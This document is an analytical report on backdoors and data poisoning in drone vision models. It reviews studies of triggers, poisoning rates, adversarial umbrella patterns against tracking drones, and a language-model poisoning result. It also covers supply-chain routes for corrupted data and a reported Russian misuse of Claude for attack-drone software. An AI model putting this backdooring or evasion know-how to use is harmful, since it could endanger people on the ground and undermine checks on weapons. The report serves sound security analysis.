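FIRA's main purpose is to find the cause of a crash when nobody can recover the drone. Before the flight, the software maps how the drone's programs pass information to one another, from the camera to the motors. During the flight, the drone sends back sensor and control data, along with the parts of the updated model that most affect its answers. The radio link is too slow to send the whole model. After a crash, investigators start from the moment the motors behaved abnormally and trace the commands backwards. If the commands trace back to the vision model, investigators rebuild it approximately from the parts received and check the copy for a backdoor.

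Huang and colleagues applied this to 48 simulated crashes, 12 for each task, and correctly attributed 46 (95.8 per cent). This is the investigation's accuracy, not the success rate of poisoning. The cases overlap a good deal because they combine four tasks with four autopilot versions and three data rates.

In one of the two failures, the slow link delivered too little of the model, and the check found some poisoned classes but not the one that had caused the crash. In the other, the check found the backdoor at the lowest data rate, missed it at the middle one and found it again at the highest. The team thinks the extra parts sent at the middle rate mostly behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning. If so, more data doesn't always make the check more reliable.

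A poisoned model caused all 48 crashes, so an investigator who blamed poisoning every time, without looking at any evidence, would have scored 100 per cent. Investigators also need to know how often the method wrongly attributes to poisoning a crash caused by wind, a flat battery or an ordinary recognition error. Measuring that would require crashes with sound models.

The method also depends on a working radio link. Huang and colleagues assume that the channel is secure and leave jamming out of their study. Investigators would receive nothing to analyse under heavy jamming, or from a drone with no communication system, such as the later V2Us.

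### Do fielded drones learn in flight?

How much these results matter in practice depends on whether military drones in service update their models during a mission, which remains an open question. Huang and colleagues write that modern drones increasingly have this ability, and cite the websites of Skydio, a US drone maker, and Wing, a delivery-drone company. Company pages are weak evidence for such a technical claim, and neither page is about an attack drone that retrains its target recognition over a battlefield.

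The closest military examples are ambiguous. Scaleout's network reportedly supports local training, but that doesn't show that the ALMA drone learned during its strike in January 2026. Russia's Mushtra-E seems to retrain models in cycles rather than continuously in flight.

Developers have ordinary reasons not to retrain a weapon in flight. Training needs more computing power than recognition does, a one-way attack drone has only minutes to benefit from it, and the developer can't test the changed model before the drone attacks. Retraining would be more useful for a reconnaissance drone that flies many missions. If it were retrained between missions, an enemy could still put patterns in front of its camera, but people could check the images and test the new model before the next flight.

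### Footage from a real aircraft

Only one of the four studies used images from a real aircraft, and it concerned landing rather than finding targets. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) looked at backdoors, also called Trojans, in the context of future air taxis and delivery aircraft in cities. The researchers flew a custom-built aircraft over several landing pads, filmed the pads in different light and from different angles, and extracted more than 5,000 images.

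The team added a small trigger pattern to 30 per cent of the training images and gave those images false labels. They then fine-tuned VGG16, a widely used pre-trained image classifier, to recognise landing zones. (A different model, DroNet, appears in the abstract.) The trained model correctly classified 96.4 per cent of clean images and 73.3 per cent of images in the test set with the trigger.

Ahmari and colleagues stress the size of the drop, but if every image in that test set carried the trigger, the model still got nearly three-quarters of them right. The trigger raised the error rate by about 23 points, from 3.6 to 26.7 per cent. That increase would be alarming for an air taxi, where one failed landing in a thousand is far too many, but the trigger would be rather unreliable for an attacker who wanted a specific aircraft to fail on a specific day.

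The paper also reports no result for an unpoisoned model shown the same pattern, a control that BadDet includes. Some of the drop could therefore be ordinary error, caused by the pattern making the pads harder to recognise, rather than an effect of the backdoor.

The 96.4 per cent score on clean images may also be inflated. The images came from videos, in which neighbouring frames are almost identical. If frames from one flight ended up in both the training set and the test set, the model was tested on some pictures nearly identical to those it was trained on. The paper doesn't say whether the team kept the flights separate.

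Landing also matters for reconnaissance drones and reusable bombers, but not for one-way attack drones, which never land.

### Triggers at different distances and angles

As a drone moves, a sign's size, position and apparent shape in the camera image change. An attack that works only when the pattern has a fixed size and is in one corner of the image, as in many laboratory tests, would have little use in the field.

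Liu and colleagues measured this weakness on DETR, a detector that uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. They trained a model with a trigger of fixed size and position. The attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time when the trigger was the same size in testing, about 70 per cent when they doubled its width, and less than 10 per cent when they shrank it to a fifth. Moving the trigger also sharply reduced the success rate. Across six attack goals, covering misclassification, disappearance and false detection, a standard fixed-position attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on average with the trigger in its usual place, but only 21 per cent when the team placed it at positions all over the image.

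Their own attack used a household object photographed from several angles. During training they pasted it into images at varying sizes and positions so that the model would learn to react to the object itself rather than to one arrangement of pixels. They used COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs with about 118,000 training images and 80 object classes.

The average success rate was 94 per cent with the trigger in its usual place and 91 per cent across all positions, so moving it now made little difference. Across all positions, attempts to cause false detections succeeded 97 to nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 99 per cent for disappearance and 79 to 83 per cent for misclassification. BadDet had also found false detections the easiest error to cause.

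Most of the poisoned models performed nearly as well on clean data as the unpoisoned detector, which had a mean average precision of 72.2. Five of the six lost at most 2.2 points, and the sixth lost 7.8.

This result is much stronger than TNO's, partly because the attacker controls more. Liu and colleagues assume a malicious supplier who trains the whole model and then publishes it for others to use. They poisoned 30 per cent of the images for misclassification and 70 per cent for disappearance. Anyone inspecting the dataset would notice that much poisoning, but the victim here receives only the finished model. A high share of poisoned images is therefore a much greater weakness in TNO's attack than in this one. However, the test used the published model more or less unchanged. A military developer would fine-tune it on images of vehicles, and the experiments don't show how much of the backdoor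 would survive.

The way successes are counted also makes the attack look more effective. The paper's formula for misclassification counts an image as a success if at least one object in it receives the false class, so a picture with five vehicles counts in full even if the detector gets four of them right. The formula also ignores whether the detector still reports the true class in a second box, the problem that Dunnett and colleagues had found in earlier success rates.

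### How close the tests come to a drone's view

Ranking the four studies by their success rates alone would be unwise because they used different models, counted success differently and gave the attacker different powers.

| Study | Images | View | How the trigger got into the picture | What the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues | 1,456 vehicle photographs, 320 × 320 pixels | Mostly from the ground | Pasted in digitally | Part of the training data and its labels |
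| Huang and colleagues | 600–1,000 simulated frames per task before flight; image size not given | Simulated drone, altitude not given | Placed in the simulated scene | What the drone saw while learning |
| Ahmari and colleagues | Over 5,000 video frames, 224 × 224 pixels | Real aircraft above landing pads, altitude not given | Embedded digitally | 30% of the training images |
| Liu and colleagues | About 118,000 everyday photographs, 640 × 640 pixels | Not from drones | Photographed from a real object, then pasted in | The whole training process |

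Image size and altitude determine how much detail of a sign reaches the model. If a drone's view is 100 metres wide and the software reduces the picture to 320 pixels across, each metre gets 3.2 pixels. A seven-metre tank is then about 22 pixels long, and a one-metre sign on it is about three pixels wide, which is hardly enough to show any pattern.

The triggers in the experiments were much larger relative to the image. TNO's smallest patch was one thirty-second of the image's width, and the smaller of the two triggers that Liu and colleagues used in their main tests was about one thirteenth. In a view 100 metres wide, these would be about three and eight metres across. An attacker could paint something that large on a roof but not easily on a truck.

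As the drone descends, its view narrows and the sign can be smaller. When the view is 20 metres wide, one thirteenth of it is about one and a half metres, a reasonable size for a sign on a vehicle. If the camera's view is about as wide as its distance from the scene, the drone is then 20 metres from the vehicle, or one second from impact at the reported speed of the Swedish test drone. A zoom lens, or a detector that examines the picture in sections at full resolution, would make the sign readable much earlier, but an attacker who didn't know the camera and the software couldn't rely on either.

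In three of the four studies, researchers added the trigger to the image by computer. An attacker in the field can't edit the picture inside an enemy drone's camera. *CIS-BA* (2025), another study of backdoors in detectors, makes this point about digital triggers generally and describes the whole field as being at an early stage. A real sign has to work despite shadow, dirt, motion blur, glare and video compression. The simulated patterns in FIRA changed with the drone's position, but a simulator reproduces the other effects only roughly.

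Other researchers have used a T-shirt as a physical trigger to set off a backdoor in detectors that look for people. However, Dunnett and colleagues cite 2024 work by Doan and colleagues, which found that attacks trained with synthetic triggers, including BadDet's, carried over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs. Doan's team improved the attack by adding photographs of physical triggers to the training data. Tests with pasted patterns therefore don't establish whether a painted sign would work or whether a better-prepared attack would fail. TNO says it doesn't know whether physical patches would behave like its digital ones.

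None of the four studies tested a complete fielded weapon, with its own camera, detector, tracker, engagement rule and operator. FIRA connected a vision model to the flight controls, but only in a simulator and without a weapon. The others measured only the model's output for single images, so they can't show whether a tracker would have corrected the error or an operator would have caught it. None of the studies tested a thermal camera, although many drones use one at night. A painted pattern that is obvious in daylight may be almost invisible in a thermal image if the paint has the same temperature as the metal around it.

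## Where could corrupted data or models enter a drone?

The experiments gave the attacker access to the training data, the model or the scene in front of a drone while it was learning. In a real programme, many people who never meet have some of that access, from the crews who film vehicles to the staff who send out software updates. How far corruption spreads depends on how many products use the same data or model.

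Militaries publish little about their checks, so the third column of this table describes common practice in software and machine learning rather than any particular programme.

| Stage | Whom the developer must trust | Usual check | Reach of one corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drone crews, archive staff, people who post footage | Image quality, source of the file | Models trained on that footage |
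| Labelling | Annotators and their supervisors | A second person reviews a sample | Models trained on those labels |
| Open dataset | Contributors, often unknown, and the host | Licence, format, spot checks | Every product that uses the dataset |
| Pre-trained model | The publisher and the publisher's own data sources | Accuracy on a standard test | Every product fine-tuned from it, if the fault survives |
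| Contractor | Staff, subcontractors, network security | Ownership, sanctions, performance of the product | All drones with that contractor's model |
| Software library | Volunteer or company maintainers, download service | Version number, digital signature | Every developer who installs that version |
| Field update | Whoever approves and sends it | Signature, short functional test | One drone if loaded by hand, a fleet if sent centrally |

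Most of these checks establish that a component works or who supplied it. But a component with a backdoor can work well in tests, and an honest supplier can pass on a defect that someone else introduced.

### Collection and labelling in the Avengers dataset

Avengers Labs is a Ukrainian platform on which companies train vision models for drones using labelled combat footage. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the dataset has 5 million frames and is growing, with most frames coming from DELTA, the country's battle-management system. The news outlet 24 Kanal reports over 6 million objects, which is compatible with the ministry's figure because one frame can show several objects.

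Developers have to trust the crews to send genuine footage, but the crews don't control everything in it. Russian forces decide what their own vehicles look like, so they can influence the dataset without access to a Ukrainian computer. This is usually harmless, since the model is supposed to learn what real Russian vehicles look like. Corrupting the dataset on a large scale would be much harder. TNO's attack had only a modest effect with 30 per cent of the images poisoned, and poisoning the same share of this dataset would mean altering and mislabelling 1.5 million frames.

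Annotators have more direct influence because they decide what counts as the right answer. Checking all their work would be expensive, but a state could afford it. Checking 5 million frames at ten seconds each would take about 14,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people. The ministry doesn't say in its announcement who labels the frames or how anyone checks the labels.

The ministry says that a detection system trained on Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in DELTA and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. Since DELTA also supplies most of the training data, one model's mistakes could affect the next model. For example, if annotators used the system's bounding boxes as draft labels, a type of vehicle that the system often misses might stay unlabelled in new frames. The ministry doesn't say whether annotators use the boxes this way.

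### What the access rules protect

Britain and Ukraine signed an AI partnership on 24 August 2026. According to the UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, Britain will be the first international partner with access to Avengers. Ukraine had shared combat training data with allies before, but Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that it had never let another country use the training infrastructure itself. In *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said Britain might use the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

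Up to 12 British companies will be able to train models on the Avengers Labs platform. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already use it, and three developments tested there are in use on the battlefield, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. One bad batch of labels could therefore affect products from dozens of companies in two countries.

The published safeguards are fairly strict. Livingstone reports that Ukraine anonymises the data, releases it after a delay and makes British companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they can't download it. Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at the Ukrainian ministry, told United24 Media that developers submit their code to the platform, which trains the model. The outlet adds that the platform follows NIST security guidelines and that major firms audit its security every year. Ukrainian applicants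 must also show that their owners and managers have no ties to Russia, and that they own no business there, are under no sanctions and don't operate in occupied territory.

These rules mainly keep the footage from leaking, and do less to ensure that the footage and its labels are correct. They should help somewhat with correctness, because a company that can only submit code has little opportunity to alter the shared data. But developers who never handle the footage also have fewer chances to notice a wrong label, so they depend more on the ministry's own checks. The ownership rules do not help keep the data correct, because they apply to the companies that use it, not the people who film and label it.

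The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* on the partnership mentions "joint assurance" and "trusted safeguards on data". Either phrase could cover integrity, but the declaration defines neither and creates no legal obligations. None of the official statements or press reports alleges that anyone has poisoned Avengers.

### Training on the other side's footage

The Avengers dataset at least has an owner who can correct it. A Russian team used data with no such owner, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude. The team, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-27005, used Claude to write software for a swarm of small attack drones. It trained a vision classifier on scraped Ukrainian combat footage, sorted the targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian systems on an allow-list, presumably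 so the drones would spare them.

Anthropic believes this was a small freelance team rather than a state body. The team claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and other official sources, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. By Anthropic's account, the software could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team tested parts of it in simulation and on real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that the software was used in an attack. Its evidence comes from the team's use of Anthropic's service, so outsiders can't easily check the account.

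The source of the footage is unknown. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone*, a commentary by the researcher John Heckman, lists soldiers' Telegram channels, compilations of drone strikes and journalists' archives as possible sources. People post such material to inform, to document crimes or to raise morale. They have no reason to make it a balanced training set, and some of them are fighting the people who scraped it.

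Sorting vehicles into "enemy" and "friendly" is also difficult because the Russian and Ukrainian armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. A classifier often has to tell them apart by markings, added armour or surroundings. Footage from Ukrainian attack drones presumably shows mostly Russian vehicles, often from above and just before a strike. Even without tampering, a model could learn to associate that view with "friendly" and misjudge a Ukrainian vehicle filmed in the same way. The allow-list wouldn't reliably prevent the opposite error, because it protects a Russian vehicle only if the classifier recognises the vehicle as Russian.

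Some developers buy combat footage instead of scraping it. Heckman cites a US company, Enabled Intelligence, which says it packaged more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage into a dataset sold for military AI training. A buyer can at least ask the seller where each clip came from and who labelled it, and can demand a correction. The members of GTG-27005 had no seller to ask and chose the footage and labels themselves, so they would bear most of the responsibility for the classifier's errors.

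### The argument about one-to-many risk

Few developers could build a detector using only their own data and models. Liezenga and colleagues write that the use of open datasets and pre-trained models is spreading from civilian to military work, because doing without them takes a lot of time and is sometimes impossible.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, an April 2026 memorandum for the Israeli think tank INSS (Institute for National Security Studies), Hershkovitz (2026) identifies three kinds of shared material that an adversary could corrupt: large datasets, pre-trained models, and the software libraries and tools that process data. Defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, so a fault in a public model can end up in a classified one without anyone breaking into a classified network. Hershkovitz calls this a "one-to-many" risk because a single corrupted resource can enter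 thousands of systems that depend on it.

He is right about how far a fault could spread, but his evidence that it would do harm in a weapon is weaker. None of the memorandum's four main cases involves a weapon. They are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, the manipulation of Wikipedia and of a large web-image collection called LAION, a Russian propaganda network, and a study of a model for setting drug doses. In its section on military systems, the memorandum presents a sticker that made vision models misread a stop sign as an example of activating "latent poisoning". But the models in the study it cites, by Eykholt and colleagues, were uncorrupted, so this was an evasion attack rather than poisoning.

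A corrupted pre-trained model also has to remain harmful after a developer fine-tunes it. In the BadDet experiments, attacks that made a detector report false objects or miss real ones survived fine-tuning much better than attacks that made it misclassify objects. A public model is therefore a more plausible source of false or missed detections than of confusion between one army's lorries and another's, especially if its publisher doesn't know which classes a military developer will add.

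Nor does sharing a component necessarily raise the average risk. Suppose an air force has 10,000 drones, and any given model has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a working backdoor. If the drones use ten independent models, 1,000 drones each, the chance that at least one model is corrupted is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

If all the drones share one model, the chance is only 1 per cent. The expected number of affected drones is 100 in both cases, but corruption in a shared model affects all 10,000 at once, leaving none to take over. A single model may be easier to protect, because the developer can spend the whole security budget on it, but an attacker has more reason to attack it.

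A corrupted software library that changes labels while preparing images for training poisons every model trained on its output. If a library alters flight commands while the drone is in the air, that is hacking rather than poisoning. A digital signature shows that a library came from its maintainers and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't help if a maintainer put the fault there or someone stole the signing key.

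### Contractors and approval

Corrupted data or models could also enter through the offices of the contractor that brings these materials together. Anthropic's report describes a second Russian group, GTG-20006, whose methods and targets were consistent with state espionage. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's design, parts and suppliers.

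Anthropic reports that the intruders stole software, but does not report that they tampered with it. They may not have been able to, because permission to read files doesn't always include permission to change them. If software of this kind were corrupted, the corruption could spread to a supplier's customers. Checks on a company's ownership would not have stopped the intruders, because they came from outside the company.

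Some contractors serve several programmes. Odessa Journal reports that Brave1 Dataroom, a second Ukrainian training platform, runs on software from the US company Palantir. Companies must complete a security procedure before they get access, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that the government wants to put computer vision on every drone at the front. In September 2025 the UK government announced that Palantir would also develop AI tools for the British military, including for targeting. A successful intrusion at Palantir could therefore affect more forces than one at a supplier with a single customer, though none of this is evidence of a fault in its software.

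Buyers usually judge suppliers by results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, published on 3 September 2026, opened a competition for vision software for a swarm of autonomous drones. The ministry will assess how the models perform rather than rely on written proposals alone, and suppliers who progress will refine their models with feedback from live exercises. Testing performance is a sensible way to find a capable model, but a backdoored model can perform as well as a clean one. The notice includes no question about where the training data came from, though the detailed requirements may.

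The taskforce sponsoring the competition is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls, according to GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment*. This makes it more important for a named person to be responsible for security checks, though the exemption doesn't necessarily mean the taskforce skips them.

Aircraft that share a component may also share its safety approval. The Royal Air Force's PYRAMID programme sets a common design for aircraft software so that different aircraft can use the same parts. *PYRAMID for avionics and mission systems (Phase 2)*, a funding competition from the UK's Defence and Security Accelerator, welcomes work on "modular safety evidence", apparently so that engineers can test a part once and reuse the evidence elsewhere. If engineers did this with a trained detector and the first test missed a backdoor, the mistaken approval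 would carry over to every aircraft that later used the detector.

### Updates in the field

Checks before delivery cover only the version delivered. The UK government said in June 2025 that drone technology in Ukraine changes every six weeks on average. A developer who issued new models at that pace would release eight or nine a year, and testing one version would do little to reveal a fault introduced in the next. The people who approve updates must therefore be trusted as much as the original developer, but they have much less time to check.

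How far corrupted data or models spread depends on how updates reach the drones. A technician loading a bad file by hand affects one drone at a time, while a central server can send the same file to a whole fleet overnight. If a drone learns only from its own camera, the corruption stays on board until someone copies the model or collects the images for training.

Shared learning removes this limit. Hershkovitz describes how a small "Trojan fleet" of compromised vehicles could upload false data and bias the central model that all the others use. His example concerns road vehicles, but a drone network that pools locally trained updates would be vulnerable in the same way. The operator of the central server has to decide which drones' updates to accept, and an unusual update may come from an attack or from a new battlefield.

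Allied forces are also exchanging more data. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes an exercise in which a British swarm sent intelligence to a British server, which immediately shared it with American and Australian servers. The system exchanged information, not detector weights, so a corrupted detector would not have spread automatically. But if an ally later trained a model on the shared data, it would have to rely on British checks of images it had not collected itself.

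### Between civilian and military use

Rescue, police, delivery and attack drones can all start from the same general vision model, because they all must pick out people, vehicles and obstacles from the air. A fault can therefore reach a weapon through a model that its publisher never intended for military use. Hershkovitz notes that operators of critical infrastructure also reuse open-source vision models, so one poisoned model could affect energy, transport and manufacturing at the same time.

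The Anglo-Ukrainian partnership shows how military data can end up in civilian products. Its first trial technology combines Ukrainian data with British software to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects people approaching a military base. The UK government says the sensor could later protect airports, prisons, railways and energy plants. False labels on drone images wouldn't necessarily affect this sensor, because it isn't a camera, but a vision model could also move from military to civilian use.

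Civilian and military agencies already buy some technology together. UKDI's *Countering Illegal Use of UAS Around Prisons and Sensitive Sites*, a British competition for defences against hostile drones, serves the prison service, the police, the nuclear decommissioning authority and the Ministry of Defence. Some aircraft also have both civilian and military uses. Janes quotes the head of Windracers, a British manufacturer, calling the cargo drone it supplies to Ukraine a "dual-use heavy-lift platform". But a backdoor would be in the vision software, which civilian and military versions of an aircraft don't necessarily share.

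Some faults would not carry over from one drone to another. A backdoor that makes a detector label lorries as tanks can't cause that error in a rescue drone whose detector has no tank class. A backdoor that makes the detector miss people could be dangerous in both kinds of drone, because a rescue drone might fly past a survivor and an attack drone might fail to recognise a civilian it should avoid. In either case, the trigger pattern would have to be on or near the person, which is unlikely to happen by chance if the pattern is rare.

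Publishers of free models often offer no guarantee and may never learn that their model is used in a weapon. The weapon's developer chose the model knowing it would go into a weapon, so the developer has the stronger duty to check it, whatever civilian law requires of the publisher. If a model is later found to be faulty, the warning may not reach everyone who uses it. A civilian company that discovers a backdoor can't alert military users it doesn't know about, and a military that discovers one may keep quiet, because a public warning would also reveal to the enemy which of its drones are vulnerable.

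## How likely is poisoning compared with simpler deception?

As of early October 2026, no government, manufacturer or independent investigator appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone poisoned the data or model of a weapon in service. This absence is hard to interpret, because a military that found a backdoor in its own drones would have good reason to keep it secret.

Warnings about poisoning of military AI are much more common than known cases. ExecutiveGov, a US trade publication, writes that adversaries are looking for ways to compromise defence AI through its data, but the article promotes a conference, and its only example involving target recognition is hypothetical. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a real incident in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship because an AI system had led analysts to believe the ship was carrying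 nuclear components to Iran. But the article doesn't say that anyone had corrupted the data, and the system advised analysts rather than guiding a weapon.

The lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only if a real case would probably have become public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially estimates a 10 per cent chance that a fielded weapon has been poisoned. Hearing of no cases should lower that estimate to about 1 per cent if a real case had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, but only to about 8 per cent if it had a 20 per cent chance.

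The second assumption seems more realistic for a well-hidden backdoor. Drones miss for many ordinary reasons, the wreckage rarely shows why, and neither side gains much by announcing the cause. A backdoor that nobody has triggered yet would have left no trace. Crude poisoning, however, visibly damages models, so if it were common, some of the many companies that train them would probably have complained. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread crude poisoning, but weak evidence against a few hidden backdoors.

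### Five conditions

Without known cases, the likelihood has to come from reasoning about what an attacker must achieve. For a backdoor to cause a wrong attack, or prevent a right one, five conditions must all hold:

1. The attacker reaches the training data, the labels or the model. Someone who posts battlefield videos online has only part of this access, because whoever downloads the footage also labels it.
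2. The corruption survives data cleaning, fine-tuning and later retraining.
3. The trigger works in the field, through the drone's own camera and in the light, distance and angle of the day.
4. The trigger is in view at the right moment. This is easiest if attackers mark their own vehicles.
5. No second check stops the error, whether by another sensor, the engagement rule or an operator.

If the conditions are independent, the overall chance is the product of the five separate chances. With invented figures of 50 per cent each, it is

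0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

and with 90 per cent each, it is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

Two analysts who disagree moderately about every step can therefore reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of almost twenty. The calculation also shows that an attack can fail four times in ten even when each step is likely to succeed.

However, the conditions are probably not independent. A developer who doesn't check incoming data may also skip the final tests, and a well-funded intelligence service will be better than an amateur at most of the steps. Suppose each condition holds 90 per cent of the time for the careless half of developers and 10 per cent of the time for the careful half. Each condition still holds 50 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that all of them hold is about 30 per cent instead of 3. Attackers would also look for the careless developers, which would raise that chance further.

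Other links between the conditions help the defender. More poisoning can make a backdoor stronger but also easier to find. Suppose heavy poisoning has a 90 per cent chance of working and a 10 per cent chance of passing the checks, and light poisoning has the reverse. Either way, the attack has a 9 per cent chance of success, compared with 25 per cent if the two conditions were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being met.

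### How many corrupted examples are enough?

Attackers can get access much more easily if they need to corrupt only a little data. Experiments by Liezenga and colleagues at TNO suggest that they need to corrupt a lot, since the attack succeeded only about half the time at best, even with 40 per cent of the images poisoned. A well-known result for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, suggests that a small amount is enough.

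Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added training documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally unless the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

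ExecutiveGov reports that 250 documents are enough to poison a language model "of any size". This goes beyond the evidence, because the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and many commercial models are much larger.

The gap between 40 per cent and 0.00016 per cent arises mainly because the language models had vastly more clean data. TNO's whole dataset had 1,456 images, so corrupting 20 per cent meant at most 291 images, and 40 per cent at most 582. TNO therefore corrupted about as many examples as Souly and colleagues did, or more, and got a worse result.

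It is unclear whether a few hundred corrupted images would still work against a military detector trained on millions of clean ones. Manoj and Blum's simple models suggest that the number of corrupted examples matters more, while Seddik and Seddik's suggest that their share does. The detector experiments described earlier mostly report poisoning as a share of one dataset, so they can't settle the question. If the number matters more, the size of a military dataset will offer less protection than it seems to.

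The figure of 250 may not apply directly to detectors. A trigger phrase has the same characters every time, while a sign on a vehicle looks different depending on distance, dirt and light. The poisoned language models also only had to produce gibberish, whereas a poisoned detector has to make a particular mistake about a particular object. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data. A document also gives a model many more chances to learn than a label does. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 420,000 tokens in total, while a mislabelled lorry provides one wrong class. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that even attacks on image classifiers transfer directly to detectors.

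The study's fine-tuning experiments are the part closest to military practice. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor in another test. They also write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they didn't show that a backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into a finished product.

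The result may be more relevant to the software that controls a drone's actions than to its detector. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, the Russian team that Anthropic tracks as GTG-27005 also developed a small onboard language model to control when its drones attack, observe or return to base. A backdoor in such a model could change what a drone does even if its detector labels everything correctly.

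### RAND's case for cheaper deception

Well before these experiments, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argued that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US research organisation RAND on 12 December 2022, they found such attacks hard to design and use, and thought that simpler methods were often cheaper and more effective. The study is now almost four years old, and it tested evasion attacks, not poisoning.

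For the main field test, the team attached printed patches to a Jeep and placed others on the ground along its route. A photographer filmed the Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors, which gave them an advantage. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. In the field, the patches interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. One of the detectors often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

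Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker might need patches the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move. But they mainly had long-range surveillance in mind, and their illustration includes an aircraft 250 kilometres from its target. A small attack drone flies right up to a vehicle. At the 20 metres per second reported for the Swedish test drone, it would cover the last 30 metres in a second and a half. The need for such large patches therefore protects a drone much better when it chooses a target from a distance than during its final approach.

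The team also calculated that if a patch hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second would still detect it every 3.3 seconds on average. A real patch might hide the vehicle for much longer, because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent.

The study's evidence that crude methods work better comes mostly from sound rather than images. A program that identified speakers from recordings was right 82 per cent of the time. A sophisticated attack, which added almost inaudible noise, reduced this to 70 per cent. Plain static reduced it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent, but making the recording quieter reduced it only to 75 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to disrupt transcription, not speaker identification. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that it could succeed every time at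 disrupting transcription, though only if the attacker fed the altered sound directly into the system.

In a radar experiment, a crude method worked at first but was easy to counter. The researchers simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, and the detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56.

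The study did not compare printed patches with netting or dummy vehicles in front of a drone's camera, and it left decoys to future work. So for drones, the claim that simpler deception works better rests more on reasoning than on measurement, though the reasoning is good. In discussing transmitters that create false radar images, Zhang and colleagues point out that fooling only the software makes no sense if the same equipment can fool people too. Similarly, a well-placed net can hide a tank from both a detector and the operator watching the video.

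Some of this scepticism applies to poisoning too, because a trigger must be large enough for the camera to resolve. A second sensor may expose either kind of attack, but only if the software combines the sensors' results sensibly. The study also describes how such safeguards can fail together. In 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser sensor killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her tracking history each time.

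### An umbrella that misled three drones

RAND's argument about what attackers know is weaker than its argument about distance. In a small test on everyday images, a fully informed attacker reduced a classifier's accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent, but an attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still reduced it to 18 per cent. That test altered the images digitally, but a more recent experiment shows that an attack can also work on real drones without access to their software or training.

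In *FlyTrap*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Xie, Fakih and colleagues used umbrellas with printed patterns against drones that follow a person. Such a drone stays at a fixed distance by keeping the tracker's box around the person the same size. If the box shrinks to half its height because the tracker has locked onto part of the umbrella, the drone reacts as if the person were twice as far away and flies closer until the distance has halved.

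The team computed the patterns using openly available tracking models, then tested the umbrellas against three commercial drones in ten flights each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in 60 per cent of flights, but never crashed. The two lighter drones start about 2 metres from the person. The DJI Neo crashed in 60 per cent of flights and the HoverAir X1 in 80 per cent. With only ten flights per drone, a measured rate of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent.

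Only one of the patterns fooled the commercial drones. This makes the attack look less reliable, but it also suggests that the pattern mattered, and not just the open umbrella.

The computed patterns also worked better than a crude alternative, contrary to RAND's results with sound. Xie and colleagues used recorded video to compare their best patterns with an ordinary photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella. The patterns scored 53.6 per cent on average and the photograph scored 36.0 per cent. With a new person in a new place, the patterns' score fell to 34.0 per cent and the photograph's to 12.6 per cent.

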